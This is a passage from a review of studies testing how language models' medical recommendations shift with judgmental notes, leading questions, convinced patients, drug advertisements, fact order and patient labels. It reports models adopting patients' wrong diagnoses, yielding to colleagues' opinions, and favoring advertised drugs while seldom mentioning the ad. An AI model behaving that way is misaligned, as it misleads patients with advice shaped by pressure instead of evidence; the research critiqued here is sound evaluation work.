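A bigger problem is that the facts in the two notes sometimes differ. The vital signs and lab results match, as Huang and colleagues intended. But in the neutral sickle cell note the man has 8 to 10 pain crises a year, while in the judgmental one he is in the department "frequently". The neutral note says he "sometimes requires more oxycodone than prescribed", and the judgmental one says he "frequently overuses oxycodone and runs out early". The man with possible fibromyalgia hopes in the neutral note that pregabalin will let him exercise, but in the judgmental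 note he refuses to exercise unless he gets it. A doctor who believed the judgmental version would have some reason to act differently, at least about prescriptions to take home.

Even a verb can carry information. A colleague may write that the cirrhosis patient has been abstinent from alcohol for 18 months, or that he "claims" to have been. Whether he still drinks matters for a transplant, and a colleague who writes "claims" may have a reason to doubt him, or may simply dislike him. The next reader can't tell which, so the verb is a poor reason to withhold a referral for an evaluation, where clinicians can find out whether he still drinks.

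A lower score is therefore good evidence that the writer's attitude influenced the decision, but it doesn't measure harm well. Harm is most plausible in the cirrhosis case, because the lab values that show how badly the patient's liver is working are the same in both notes. To measure harm, clinicians would have to choose the right action for each patient from the facts alone, and the researchers would have to drop the pairs of notes that differ in more than tone.

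A 2018 experiment by Goddu and colleagues found that clinicians react to such notes too, and Huang and colleagues cite it as evidence that physicians treat patients less aggressively after reading stigmatizing language. But the experiment can't support the claim in Huang and colleagues' summary that models "exacerbate" human bias, because that would require giving people and models the same text, and no clinicians read the four new notes.

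### Questions that assume an answer

A patient's question can be leading without being judgmental. "Does this treatment work?" and "Does this treatment not work?" concern the same evidence, so a model given that evidence should reach the same conclusion for both. Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *This Treatment Works, Right?*, tested whether eight models do so: GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3, Llama 4 Maverick, two sizes of Qwen3 and two of the medical model HuatuoGPT-o1.

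They started from 368 reviews by Cochrane, an organization that pools the results of clinical trials, and wrote matched positive and negative questions about each treatment. The model received summaries of the same trials with both questions. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then classified each reply by whether it described the medical outcome as higher, lower or the same with the treatment, or as uncertain.

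To allow for randomness in the replies, Yun and colleagues also asked the positive question twice and counted how often the two replies agreed.

| Questions | Positive question asked twice | Positive and negative question | Difference (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All questions in technical language | 76.2% | 72.0% | 4.2 |
| Single questions | 75.4% | 72.4% | 3.0 |
| Questions within a four-turn conversation | 78.4% | 70.7% | 7.7 |
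| Two question types, technical language | 76.1% | 71.5% | 4.6 |
| The same two types, plain language | 75.5% | 71.9% | 3.6 |

Opposite questions led to different conclusions 28.0% of the time, compared with 23.8% when the same question was asked twice. Slant accounts for only about four points of the disagreement, and the rest probably comes from randomness in the replies and mistakes by the model that classified them. With thousands of pairs, the four-point difference is very unlikely to be chance, but it may not be entirely due to slant. Yun and colleagues never asked the negative question twice, and replies to "How ineffective is X for Y?" might vary more just because it is an odd question.

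The conversations put more pressure on the model. The patient first asks how effective the treatment is, or how ineffective, depending on the framing. The patient then mentions a friend's experience and online testimonials, and next asks the model to agree that the treatment is safe, or dangerous. Finally, the patient thanks the model and promises to take the treatment "as you recommended", or to avoid it because the model supposedly discouraged it, regardless of its earlier answers. The gap between the two framings generally widened from turn to turn, though not for GPT-5.1 or the larger HuatuoGPT.

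Some of the paired questions also differ in substance. Asking for studies that show a treatment is good should turn up different studies than asking for ones that show it is harmful, and whether a friend got better is weak evidence about whether a treatment works. But an anecdote should count for very little beside the trials, so it should rarely reverse a conclusion. Yun and colleagues also measured agreement rather than accuracy, so two replies that agreed could both be wrong.

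Plain language made no measurable difference. In one pair, the researchers changed "adjuvant radiotherapy and/or chemotherapy" for "uterine carcinosarcoma" to "treatment after surgery" for "womb cancer", and across such pairs the models' answers agreed about as often as before. This suggests that simple words alone, without the metaphor of the retold exam cases, may not do much harm when the model has good sources. But the patients here ask one short question and don't describe any symptoms.

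### Patients who have already chosen a diagnosis

Patients often arrive with a diagnosis in mind. BiasMedQA, a 2024 test by Schmidgall and colleagues, uses seven added sentences that each favor a wrong answer, and one of them describes a patient who is convinced of it. According to the other six, doctors diagnose it most often, the model recently diagnosed it in a similar patient, the model was earlier confident of it, most colleagues are thought to favor it, the hospital has used it for ten years, or people from the patient's culture treat it with herbs.

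GPT-4 answered 72.7% of questions correctly without a sentence favoring a wrong answer and lost 5.1 points on average with one. Llama 2 70B lost 20.1 points. Saying that most colleagues favor the wrong answer reduced accuracy the most, by 14.0 points for GPT-4, whereas telling GPT-4 that it had earlier been confident of the wrong answer reduced its accuracy by only 0.2. The paper's introduction puts the loss at 10% to 26%, which doesn't match the results for GPT-4, so the ranking of the sentences is more useful than the exact figures. The sentences are also crude, since patients don't say that medical sources suggest "the correct answer", and a hospital can't have been "using" a diagnosis for ten years.

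Zuo, Wan and Wang (2026), in *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, used simulated conversations to test the effect of a patient's mistaken belief. GPT-4o mini played the patient in each of the MedQA test cases. The tested model never saw the exam text and had to learn about the case over three rounds of dialogue before choosing an answer. In half of the consultations, the patient described the case neutrally. In the other half, the patient believed the most plausible wrong answer, stressed whatever supported it and played down the rest.

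Zuo and colleagues also tried three instructions to the model: look for bias in what the patient said, consider all relevant medical aspects, and separate objective facts from subjective content before deciding. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, and the last three columns all refer to the convinced patient.

| Model | Neutral patient | Convinced patient | Look for bias | Consider everything | Separate facts from opinion |
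| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 82.3 | 73.8 | 76.0 | 78.6 | 70.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 72.8 | 65.8 | 63.3 | 69.5 | 67.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.5 | 47.5 | 45.0 | 50.0 | 40.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 68.0 | 48.5 | 49.0 | 54.0 | 51.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 64.0 | 25.0 | 32.8 | 29.6 | 19.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 61.3 | 35.5 | 37.3 | 39.8 | 33.0 |

When the patient was convinced of a wrong answer, the models' accuracy fell by 7 to 39 points. GPT-3.5 Turbo did no better than guessing, and 81% of its errors matched the patient's belief, so it gave the patient's wrong answer in about 61% of all cases. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, 46.7% of errors matched the patient's belief.

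Zuo and colleagues compare these shares with the one-third expected if errors were spread randomly across each question's three wrong options. That baseline is too low because they deliberately had the patient suggest the most tempting wrong answer, which a model that errs is likely to choose even when the patient has no opinion. GPT-3.5 Turbo's 81% is hard to explain that way, but Gemini 1.5 Pro's 46.7% might be close to its usual rate. The share of errors that fell on the same option with neutral patients would show how much of each figure was due to the patient's suggestion.

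Of the three instructions, only "consider everything" helped all six models, by 2.5 to 5.5 points. It recovered about half of the loss for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro but only an eighth for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The instruction doesn't mention the patient's belief, so it might make a model more careful with any patient. Telling models to separate facts from opinion made four of the six worse. Zuo and colleagues think that a patient's bias is hard to isolate because it is mixed with plausible symptoms. Lowering the temperature didn't help either. Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B lost another 13.3 points, perhaps because a model that always follows the most probable continuation is less likely to depart from a conclusion already suggested in the conversation.

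The reasoning model o1-mini did much better. When it conducted the whole consultation, it scored 87.2% with neutral patients and 85.1% with convinced ones. Zuo and colleagues then had the other models conduct the interviews and o1-mini choose the answers from the transcripts. With convinced patients, this raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's result from 25.0% to 63.7% but slightly lowered GPT-4o's, to 72.8%. These scores were 10 to 21 points below what o1-mini achieved when it interviewed convinced patients itself. Weaker models therefore lose some accuracy during the interview, when they may follow up on the patient's theory and leave other questions unasked.

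All of these models date from 2024. The simulated patient is also unusually stubborn. It settles on a wrong diagnosis at the start, never changes its mind, and uses phrases such as "a bulging disc impinging on a lumbar spinal nerve". Zuo and colleagues say their figures may therefore overstate the effect in routine consultations. The convinced patient may also have sometimes mentioned a decisive finding so briefly that the model had less information to use, although the instructions required the patient to keep the facts.

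### Doctors, relatives and advertisements

In BiasMedQA, the supposed opinion of colleagues reduced accuracy more than any other added sentence. Lim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries*, examined what makes such an opinion persuasive. They altered exam questions by adding a remark that other physicians, either experienced or inexperienced, had firmly ruled out the correct answer or thought that it "might not be" right.

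Firm remarks misled the eight models more than hedged remarks did, and remarks from experienced physicians misled them more than remarks from inexperienced ones. Giving more weight to experience is sensible in itself, because a senior colleague who has ruled out a diagnosis may know of a test that the note leaves out. But an exam question includes all the information needed to answer it, so the models should have relied on the case details.

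GPT-4o was the most easily misled of the eight models, and Gemini 1.5 Pro was more easily misled than the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash. Two small Llama 3 models hardly changed and sometimes improved. Zuo and colleagues found the reverse with patients who were convinced of a diagnosis: the stronger models were misled least. Stronger models may follow a doctor's theory more readily than a patient's. The study design could also explain part of the difference, because small models have fewer correct answers to lose and because a remark that dismisses the right answer also mentions it.

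Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) included the opinions of relatives and friends in the experiment they describe in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a health tool for the public, on January 7, 2026, and about 40 million people were using it daily within weeks, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026). The experiment began two days after the launch. The researchers wrote 30 clinical scenarios, each with and without test results, and ran each of the resulting 60 vignettes in 16 versions that varied the patient's race, gender and access to care. In half of the versions, a relative or friend played the symptoms down.

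The tool had to choose between staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, and going to the emergency department. Three physicians had set the right answers in advance, and for half of the vignettes they accepted two adjacent options. For a patient with a suspected clot in the leg, for example, they accepted either going to the emergency department or seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

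In these borderline cases, the tool departed from its baseline recommendation 3.3% of the time without the reassuring remark and 13.3% of the time with it. Ramaswamy and colleagues describe this as anchoring, with most shifts toward less urgent care. But that majority was only 21 of 40, and 8 of the 40 shifts occurred without any remark. Of the 32 that followed a remark, between 13 and 21 were toward less urgent care, so at least a third went the other way. If the tool had simply treated the relative's remark as true, nearly all 32 should have been toward less urgent care. The remark clearly made the recommendations less stable, but the evidence that it made them less urgent is weak.

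Few of the shifts were dangerous, as only 3 of the 480 borderline replies fell below the lowest level the physicians considered safe. In the clear cases that needed a doctor within two days, the tool underestimated the urgency in 17.9% of replies without the remark and 13.4% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. Race, gender and access to care had no significant effect, although the numbers are too small to rule one out.

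The tool's worst errors had little to do with relatives. In 33 of 64 replies about emergencies, it told patients to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, and 28 of those replies concerned a single asthma scenario. It was right all 128 times on four textbook emergencies, including stroke and anaphylaxis. The answer format may also matter, because the tool had to pick one letter. In ordinary use, it could have advised waiting unless certain symptoms appeared.

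Even an advertiser, who has no connection with the patient, can influence which drug a model chooses. Shryock (2026), in *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads*, describes a trial that Omar and colleagues published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in November 2026. They tested 12 models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies on 33 physician-written cases, presented either alone or directly after a real, clearly labeled drug advertisement. The patient and the treatment options stayed the same. Across 258,559 replies, the models chose the advertised drug 35% of the time without the advertisement and 47.6% of the time with it.

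In four cases, models went from never choosing the advertised drug to always choosing it. If all 12 models had done so and each case counts equally, those four cases would account for about 12 of the 12.6 points. The average is a poor guide to how a particular model will treat a particular patient, because either the advertisements worked mainly in a few cases or only some of the models switched completely.

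The advertisements didn't clearly increase recommendations for unsupported supplements or clearly inferior drugs. The models often switched from one medically appropriate treatment to another, so a doctor who checked a single reply might find nothing wrong. Most replies wouldn't reveal the influence either. In a subset of free-text answers, the models mentioned the advertisement only 29.9% of the time, although they repeated its claims more often.

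## The order in which the facts arrive

Unlike the judgmental notes, leading questions and advertisements, changing the order of the facts adds nothing to the text, which makes it easier to say how a model should respond. The order should make no difference once the model has every fact, though it can affect even a perfect reasoner's conclusions while the facts are still arriving.

Suppose a breathless patient has either heart failure or a clot in the lungs, and heart failure is four times as likely at the outset. Swelling in both ankles triples the odds of heart failure, and a sudden onset divides them by six. (The numbers are invented.) Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, multiplies these numbers:

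odds of heart failure against a clot = 4 × 3 × 1/6 = 2

A doctor who knows both findings should favor heart failure by 2 to 1 whichever came first, because multiplication gives the same result in any order. Simply multiplying assumes that the two findings are unrelated among patients with the same disease, but order shouldn't matter even if they are related, because the doctor ends up with the same evidence either way.

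The doctor's opinion does depend on the order of the facts until she has heard them all. After hearing only about the ankles, she should favor heart failure by 12 to 1. After hearing only about the sudden onset, she should favor a clot by 3 to 2. If she has to treat the patient after hearing only one fact, the treatment will depend on which fact came first, even though she has made no error in reasoning.

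Order can also carry a little information, since a patient may begin with whatever worries him most, so there is some reason for a model to give the opening symptom extra weight. But a test of order has to separate the answers a model gives partway through a case from those it gives after receiving all the facts.

### Triage from a growing conversation

According to *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (Srirag, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), Hager and colleagues showed in 2024 that a model's diagnostic accuracy depends on how much information it receives and in what order.

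Their own experiment concerns the conversation between a triage nurse and a patient. The nurse asks why the patient has come, takes vital signs, asks about the history and assigns a level from 1 to 5 on the Emergency Severity Index. Level 1 patients need an immediate life-saving intervention. Level 2 patients are at high risk, confused or in severe pain. The other levels depend on how many kinds of resource, such as blood tests or scans, the patient will probably need: two or more for level 3, one for level 4 and none for level 5. Dangerous vital signs can move a patient from level 3 to level 2.

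Srirag and colleagues started from 425 real emergency department records, spread about evenly across the five levels. Real triage conversations are unavailable because of privacy rules, so they had language models turn each record into a conversation of about 20 turns. Two emergency clinicians wrote another 50 conversations.

Each of six models first assigned a level from the complete written record, then assigned one at each of five checkpoints in the conversation. The first checkpoint included only the opening four turns, which contain the chief complaint. The others included those turns plus 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the rest. The models answered without reasoning first.

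The researchers scored the answers with quadratic weighted kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and penalizes large errors more than small ones:

κ = 1 − Σ wᵢⱼ Oᵢⱼ / Σ wᵢⱼ Eᵢⱼ, with wᵢⱼ = (i − j)²

Here Oᵢⱼ is the share of patients whom the model put at level i and whose record lists level j. Eᵢⱼ is the share expected by chance if the model used each level just as often but ignored the patient. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Because the difference between levels is squared, confusing level 1 with level 5 counts 16 times as much as confusing neighboring levels.

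| Model | Complete record | Opening four turns | Whole conversation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.701 | 0.392 | 0.346 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.592 | 0.316 | 0.332 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.612 | 0.385 | 0.339 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.629 | 0.473 | 0.457 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 0.604 | 0.448 | 0.347 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 0.638 | 0.461 | 0.391 |

All six models did much worse with the simulated conversation than with the record. None did significantly better at the end of the conversation than after the chief complaint, and both Qwen models did significantly worse. On the 50 conversations that clinicians wrote, the final scores were higher, between 0.48 and 0.63, but they also didn't change significantly from the first checkpoint to the last. With so few conversations, a useful improvement could easily go undetected.

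The models put too many patients at levels 2 and 3 and rated some of the most urgent patients too low. They also agreed with one another much more than with the records, so a majority vote would mostly repeat their shared mistakes.

Srirag and colleagues also tried switching on the models' own reasoning, telling the models to list the important findings and plan before applying the triage rules, and taking the majority of five answers. By the end of the simulated conversations, none of the three methods beat the plain prompt for any model. With reasoning on, Claude Opus 4.6's score fell from 0.346 to 0.289.

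### Moving and removing the chief complaint

To find out which part of the conversation the models relied on, the researchers deleted the first four turns, moved them to the end, shuffled the conversation, or deleted stretches of later turns.

Deleting the opening lowered agreement by 0.03 to 0.21 at the first checkpoint. Even when the models could see everything else, the deletion lowered agreement by 0.01 to 0.09, and the drop was statistically significant for three of the six models. Moving the opening turns to the end did not significantly change any model's final score, and neither did shuffling. Deleting later parts of the simulated conversations had almost no effect.

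The models therefore seem to rely on the content of the chief complaint rather than its position. In the 1974 blackboard experiment, by contrast, students gave a larger estimate when the large numbers came first. Srirag and colleagues call their result chief-complaint anchoring, but it looks more like over-reliance on one kind of fact than on whichever fact comes first.

Some of that reliance is appropriate, because the first step in triage is to decide whether the patient needs immediate life-saving treatment or is at high risk, and a nurse can often do this from the chief complaint and the first vital signs. Later turns also repeat information from the opening. When the researchers hid the opening and asked the models to infer the chief complaint from the later turns, the answers were fairly close to the recorded complaint. This repetition may explain why three models showed no measurable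 loss without the opening, and it means the paper's claim that the useful signal lies in the opening turns is too strong.

The agreement score can also miss changes in individual answers. If shuffling made ten right answers wrong and ten wrong answers right, the score would hardly change. A researcher has to compare the answers case by case to learn whether order changes the answer for a particular patient.

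### Do the models use what they hear later?

Srirag and colleagues conclude that models extract the important facts from later turns but don't combine them into a better decision. The evidence that models extract these facts is fairly good. The researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 to pick out warning signs from everything after the opening. In the simulated conversations, the two models agreed on an average of 3.8 warning signs for the most urgent patients and 1.8 for the least urgent.

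For integration, the researchers measured surprisal, which shows how unlikely a model considers the correct answer:

surprisal = −ln p(correct level | conversation so far)

Surprisal is 0.69 when the model gives the correct level a probability of one half, and 2.30 when it gives it one in ten. If later facts helped, surprisal should fall during a conversation, but in the simulated conversations it rose in all four open-weight models, by between 0.74 and 1.82. For Qwen 3.5 27B it rose from 2.51 to 3.71, which means the typical probability for the correct level fell from about 8% to about 2%.

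However, surprisal can rise without the model moving away from the right answer. Suppose a model is right for about half of its patients and gives the level it ranks highest a probability of 60%, with the rest spread evenly over the other four. Its average surprisal is 1.4. If it makes the same decisions with 99% confidence, its average surprisal rises to 3.0, because each mistake now adds far more surprisal.

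Something like this may have happened here. Gemma 4 31B agreed best with the records at every checkpoint but had the highest surprisal of the four models, ending at 10.27. On the clinicians' own conversations, surprisal fell for Gemma 4 E4B and rose for the other three. The flat agreement scores are better evidence than the surprisal figures that later facts didn't help. Judging by the surprisal figures, the models probably also became more confident without becoming more accurate.

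### Clinicians who could wait

In another test, three clinicians read 50 of the simulated conversations. At each checkpoint they could assign a level or wait to read more. Their scores were 0.887, 0.929 and 0.943. The models had the same choice, and the best, Gemma 4 31B, scored 0.295. Most models assigned a level after 25% or 50% of the later turns, while the clinicians tended to wait longer.

The clinicians' scores show that the conversations contained enough information to find the right level, so missing facts can't explain why the models did worse than they had with the written records. It is less clear that the models did worse because they answered too early. When they had to answer at every checkpoint, more information didn't improve their answers. Gemma 4 E4B scored between 0.32 and 0.39 at each checkpoint across all 425 conversations, but only 0.009 on these 50 when it could choose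 when to answer. Answering too early can hardly explain that difference by itself. The 50 conversations may have been harder for the models, or the new instructions may have confused them.

The human scores may also be inflated. The clinicians had between three months and two years of experience in emergency departments, so near-perfect agreement is a little surprising. A language model wrote the conversations from records with a known triage level, and it may have made the signs of urgency plainer than a real patient would.

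### The point of sufficient evidence

Researchers need to say when a diagnosis would have been justified before they can call it premature. Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026) do this in *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* with MedEVM, a test built from 1,050 published case reports, each split into about 26 separate facts. The model sees ten possible diagnoses and then receives one fact at a time. After each fact it must either wait or give a final answer. If it is still waiting when the facts run out, it fails the case.

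The point of sufficient evidence, written t*, is the earliest fact at which the evidence so far rules out all but the correct diagnosis:

t* = min { t : C(t) = {correct diagnosis} }

C(t) is the set of diagnoses that remain compatible with the first t facts. In one case, a 56-year-old man has been losing hearing in one ear for a year. He had surgery on that ear long ago, his eardrum is thick and partly drawn in, and surgeons find a clay-like substance behind it. Several diagnoses remain possible until the ninth fact, a laboratory report of branching fungal threads in the tissue. The correct diagnosis is a fungus ball in the middle ear, so t* is 9.

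Three language models marked this point independently, and Feng and colleagues kept only the cases on which all three agreed. Five graduate researchers with medical backgrounds then reviewed 200 of these cases and, by majority vote, judged 94% of them accurately marked. The standard is strict, and on average the point comes at about the 21st fact. A doctor would often begin treatment before excluding every alternative, so a clinician would not always criticize an early answer in MedEVM.

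Models differed widely in when they answered. Qwen3-8B answered too early in 99.1% of cases and Kimi K2.5 in 15.8%. But DeepSeek-V4-Flash and the two Kimi models were sometimes too cautious, and never answered in 31% to 37% of cases.

Feng and colleagues also switched on thinking mode in seven models, so that each model wrote out its reasoning before each decision. The table gives the percentage of all cases that each model answered too early and the percentage of its answers that were correct.

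| Model | Too early, thinking off | Too early, thinking on | Correct, thinking off | Correct, thinking on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.1 | 99.7 | 10.9 | 11.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 78.6 | 99.7 | 30.5 | 12.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 35.3 | 99.6 | 59.2 | 13.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 49.7 | 99.6 | 55.4 | 17.3 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 41.0 | 94.9 | 70.2 | 37.8 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 36.6 | 94.1 | 72.9 | 36.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 24.6 | 97.3 | 70.5 | 28.5 |

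Thinking made the models answer earlier, and accuracy fell in six of the seven. Even if answers within two facts of t* count as timely, at least 85% were still too early. This contrasts with o1-mini, the reasoning model that largely resisted patients who were convinced of a wrong diagnosis. One difference is that o1-mini had a fixed three rounds of dialogue and couldn't stop sooner. When a model can stop at any time, writing out an argument for a diagnosis may lead it to treat the case as settled. Feng and colleagues didn't test that explanation, but they found that forcing models to wait until t* raised accuracy.

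Models also diagnose prematurely when they read real hospital notes. *Ask Before You Diagnose* (Presacan, Grama et al., 2026) gave nine models 1,048 anonymized notes from a psychiatric hospital in Romania, revealing each note section by section, from the presenting symptoms to other relevant illnesses. Psychiatrists marked the earliest section that justified a diagnosis. The models often made a diagnosis before that section, and these early diagnoses were less accurate than those they made on time. Telling the models to be careful reduced early diagnoses but also made them decline to diagnose more of the cases that the psychiatrists considered clear enough.

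### Putting the same evidence in a different order

MedEVM also allows case-by-case comparison, which an agreement score can't provide. Feng and colleagues shuffled the facts before t* in up to four ways and left everything from t* onward in place, so a model that waited until t* would have the same facts in every version. The researchers counted the outcome as changed when the model gave a different diagnosis, or answered in one version but never in the other.

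Reordering changed between 29.0% and 52.9% of outcomes, depending on the model. To see whether the models' opinions had changed too, the researchers measured the probability that a model gave to each of the ten diagnoses at t*. They compared the probabilities P and Q from two orders with a measure called Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD = ½ Σ P ln(P/M) + ½ Σ Q ln(Q/M), where M = (P + Q)/2

The measure is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical and about 0.69 when they don't overlap at all. The averages ranged from 0.009 to 0.044, so the models assigned similar probabilities when the same facts came in a different order. Feng and colleagues conclude that order affects how models act on the evidence even when it barely changes the probabilities they assign.

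That conclusion needs some care because the two results cover different cases. The researchers could compare beliefs at t* only when the model had waited that long in both orders, while the 29.0% to 52.9% result also includes every case in which the model answered sooner. A model that answers after five facts has seen a different five in the shuffled version. As with the swollen ankles, a different answer may be reasonable given those facts, even though the model was wrong to answer so soon.

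Among the pairs that reached t* in both orders, eight of the nine models changed the outcome in 6.2% to 20.6%. The ninth, Qwen3-8B, waited long enough in only seven cases. These are the relevant figures for whether order matters once the evidence is in, and they are not small. But Feng and colleagues also found that merely reassigning the letters A to J among the ten diagnoses changed 9.7% to 28.8% of outcomes. That control covers all cases, including those with early answers, so the comparison isn't exact. Still, much of the apparent sensitivity to order may be the same general instability that changes a model's answer when the letters change.

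The similarity of beliefs is also reported only as an average. For Qwen3-32B, the published average divergence of 0.044 could come from small differences across all pairs, or from complete reversals in about 6% of pairs and no difference in the rest.

A related experiment comes closer to anchoring in the original sense. In 318 cases, Feng and colleagues inserted either a weak or a strong version of a finding that favored a particular wrong diagnosis. For the man with the fungus ball, the strong version was an ear test that suggested trapped fluid. When the finding came early, the strong version lowered accuracy by 1.0 to 26.7 points more than the weak one. After all the original facts had arrived, including the decisive one, the models still gave the wrong diagnosis 4 to 13 percentage points more probability, although the decisive fact should have removed nearly all of that difference.

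But a misleading finding also did harm when it arrived just after t*. The correct diagnosis then ended up first 3.9 to 17.9 points less often. So the models had trouble discounting misleading evidence in general, not only evidence that came first.

### Laboratory results and early answers

Some kinds of fact may be more likely than others to prompt a model to answer. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis*, studied this with MINT, a set of 1,035 exam-style cases split into pieces, 600 of them from MedQA. They tested 11 models in two ways. In one, the model received the question and answer options at the start, with instructions to wait until it had enough information to answer. It could change its answer later. In the other, it received the question only after the whole case.

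The researchers found that more than 55% of first answers came within the first two turns. The medical model Med42-70B answered 99.9% of cases before receiving any facts about the patient. GPT-5-mini did this in 5.9% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 3.7%.

The table shows accuracy on the MedQA cases for four models that nearly always gave an answer.

| Model | Whole case at once | First answer | Answer after the last piece | Question shown last |
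| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5-mini | 95.5% | 76.5% | 94.8% | 95.0% |
| o4-mini | 95.3% | 76.3% | 93.6% | 94.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.0% | 61.4% | 88.8% | 86.0% |
| Med42-70B | 86.3% | 38.5% | 68.3% | 79.0% |

The models' first answers were much less accurate than their answers to the whole case, but three of the four models made up almost all of the difference by the end. GPT-5-mini changed a wrong first answer to the right one in 20.0% of the cases and a right one to a wrong one in 1.7%. Strong anchoring on the first answer should have made such corrections less common. Med42-70B made up only part of the difference and did better when it didn't see the question until the end, so its early guess may well have influenced its final answer.

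Whether an early answer does harm depends partly on what happens next. In MedEVM, an early answer ends the case. In a chat, a patient might leave after the first reply, or keep typing and receive a better one.

Fang and colleagues then moved the laboratory results in 249 MedQA cases to the second, fifth or tenth of ten turns. GPT-5-mini gave its first answer in the same turn as the results in 75.0% of cases when they came at turn 2, 13.9% when they came at turn 5 and 8.3% when they came at turn 10. At turn 2, the figure was 88.0% for diseases that doctors diagnose mainly from laboratory results and 45.5% for other diseases.

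Part of the contrast arises because the model had already answered many of the cases by turn 5, and even more by turn 10, so fewer remained in which a laboratory result could prompt a first answer. Laboratory results changed when GPT-5-mini first answered, but in this test, presenting them early made little difference to how often that answer was correct overall (76.8%, 77.6% and 77.1% for the three positions).

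According to the paper's summary, holding back such results would prevent an accuracy drop of up to 23.3 points. That figure matches a different comparison, between showing Claude Sonnet 4.6 the question first and showing it last, with the laboratory results late both times. It is therefore evidence about the timing of the question, not the results.

### The questions a model asks after an opening diagnosis

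In all these tests, the model receives the facts on a preset schedule. In a consultation, the doctor's questions determine which facts emerge, so an early idea can shape the evidence as well as the conclusion. Kesmen, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) examined this in *CLIMB*, using synthetic patients with one to four conditions at once. The model receives the patient's age, sex and opening complaint, along with a list of possible conditions. It can then ask a simulated patient up to 20 questions, and it must name every condition the patient has.

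None of the six models named the exact set of conditions in more than 10% of interviews. The detailed experiments used GPT-5.6 with its reasoning switched off. In one of them, each patient had two equally severe conditions, and the opening complaint came from only one. GPT-5.6 found the condition behind the opening complaint about twice as often as the other. Its most common final answer included the first condition and left out the second, even though it had been told that several diseases could coexist and that it should keep investigating.

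In another experiment, the researchers changed the two symptoms that followed the opening complaint so that they could come from either condition, not just the first. GPT-5.6 then found the second condition in 51% of patients, up from 37%. The early symptoms therefore affected which conditions it found, but even after the change it named both in only 32% of patients, up from 27%.

Kesmen and colleagues also compared GPT-5.6 with a decision tree that always asks the question expected to reduce uncertainty the most. GPT-5.6 asked more questions but gained less information from each. Poor questions only partly explain the gap, because GPT-5.6 still did worse than the tree when it received the tree's findings, or even the patient's full record. A simple statistical classifier recovered most pairs of conditions from those same records. However, the tree and the classifier had been trained on thousands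 of patients generated by the same computer program, so they could use regularities that no doctor or language model could have known.

Premature closure means that a doctor stops considering reasonable alternatives after reaching an initial diagnosis. To test whether GPT-5.6 had simply stopped too soon, the researchers made it continue to 20 questions and checked its list of diagnoses after each one. The final list included an average of 1.3 correct diagnoses for patients with two conditions and 1.9 for patients with four. Most of the diagnoses it added during the extra questions were wrong.

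Waiting helped in MedEVM because the decisive fact would arrive whatever the model did, but a patient in an interview may never mention such a fact unless someone asks.

### One mechanism or several?

Anchoring, as Tversky and Kahneman described it, does not seem to explain all these failures. If it did, moving the opening fact to the end should weaken its influence, but in the triage conversations this made no measurable difference to agreement. Early answers should also be hard to give up, but GPT-5-mini gave up most of its wrong ones. The best evidence for anchoring is that a misleading finding kept some of its influence after the decisive fact had arrived, and that GPT-5.6 pursued the opening condition. But a misleading finding also did harm when it came late, and the opening condition had an advantage because the model didn't need to ask about it.

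The results fit better with at least three separate weaknesses. A model may answer too soon, as most did in MINT and many did in MedEVM. It may have all the facts and weigh them badly, as in the triage conversations. Or it may ask questions that only add detail to the view it has already formed, as in CLIMB. A model can have one of these weaknesses without the others. GPT-5-mini answered too soon but weighed the facts well once it had them, whereas the triage models made errors even when the researchers made them read to the end.

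The weaknesses may still share a cause. Medical exam questions nearly always supply a complete case and call for an answer, so a model that has learned from many of them may treat any medical text as a complete question. That would explain the early answers and perhaps the weak questioning, but not the poor triage at the end of a complete conversation. The four experiments also used different models and tasks, so some of the apparent differences between the weaknesses may come from the tests themselves. Separating the weaknesses would require testing one model on one set of cases under all the conditions: with the facts in several orders, with answers at fixed points, with a free choice of when to answer, and with the model asking its own questions.

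## What changes when a patient is described as poor, unhoused or uninsured

Telling a model that a patient is homeless, unlike reordering the facts of a case, gives it new information that it may have good reason to use. To test the effect, researchers run paired tests that change a single label. For example, they describe the patient in "a 45-year-old patient with lower back pain" as unhoused, high-income or Black, and keep every symptom and measurement the same.

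Changing only the label that describes a patient avoids the main weakness of the retold exam cases, whose versions differed in more than voice. But it makes the cases less realistic, because few doctors would write "a 45-year-old middle-income patient".

### One changed label in emergency cases

The best-known label-swap study exists in two versions. In the first, *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (2024), Omar, Soffer and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 500 emergency department cases. Two physicians checked 200 of them and revised fewer than 5%. Each case had one unlabeled version and 23 labeled ones, with labels describing the patient's gender identity, race or ethnicity, sexual orientation, and income, work or housing.

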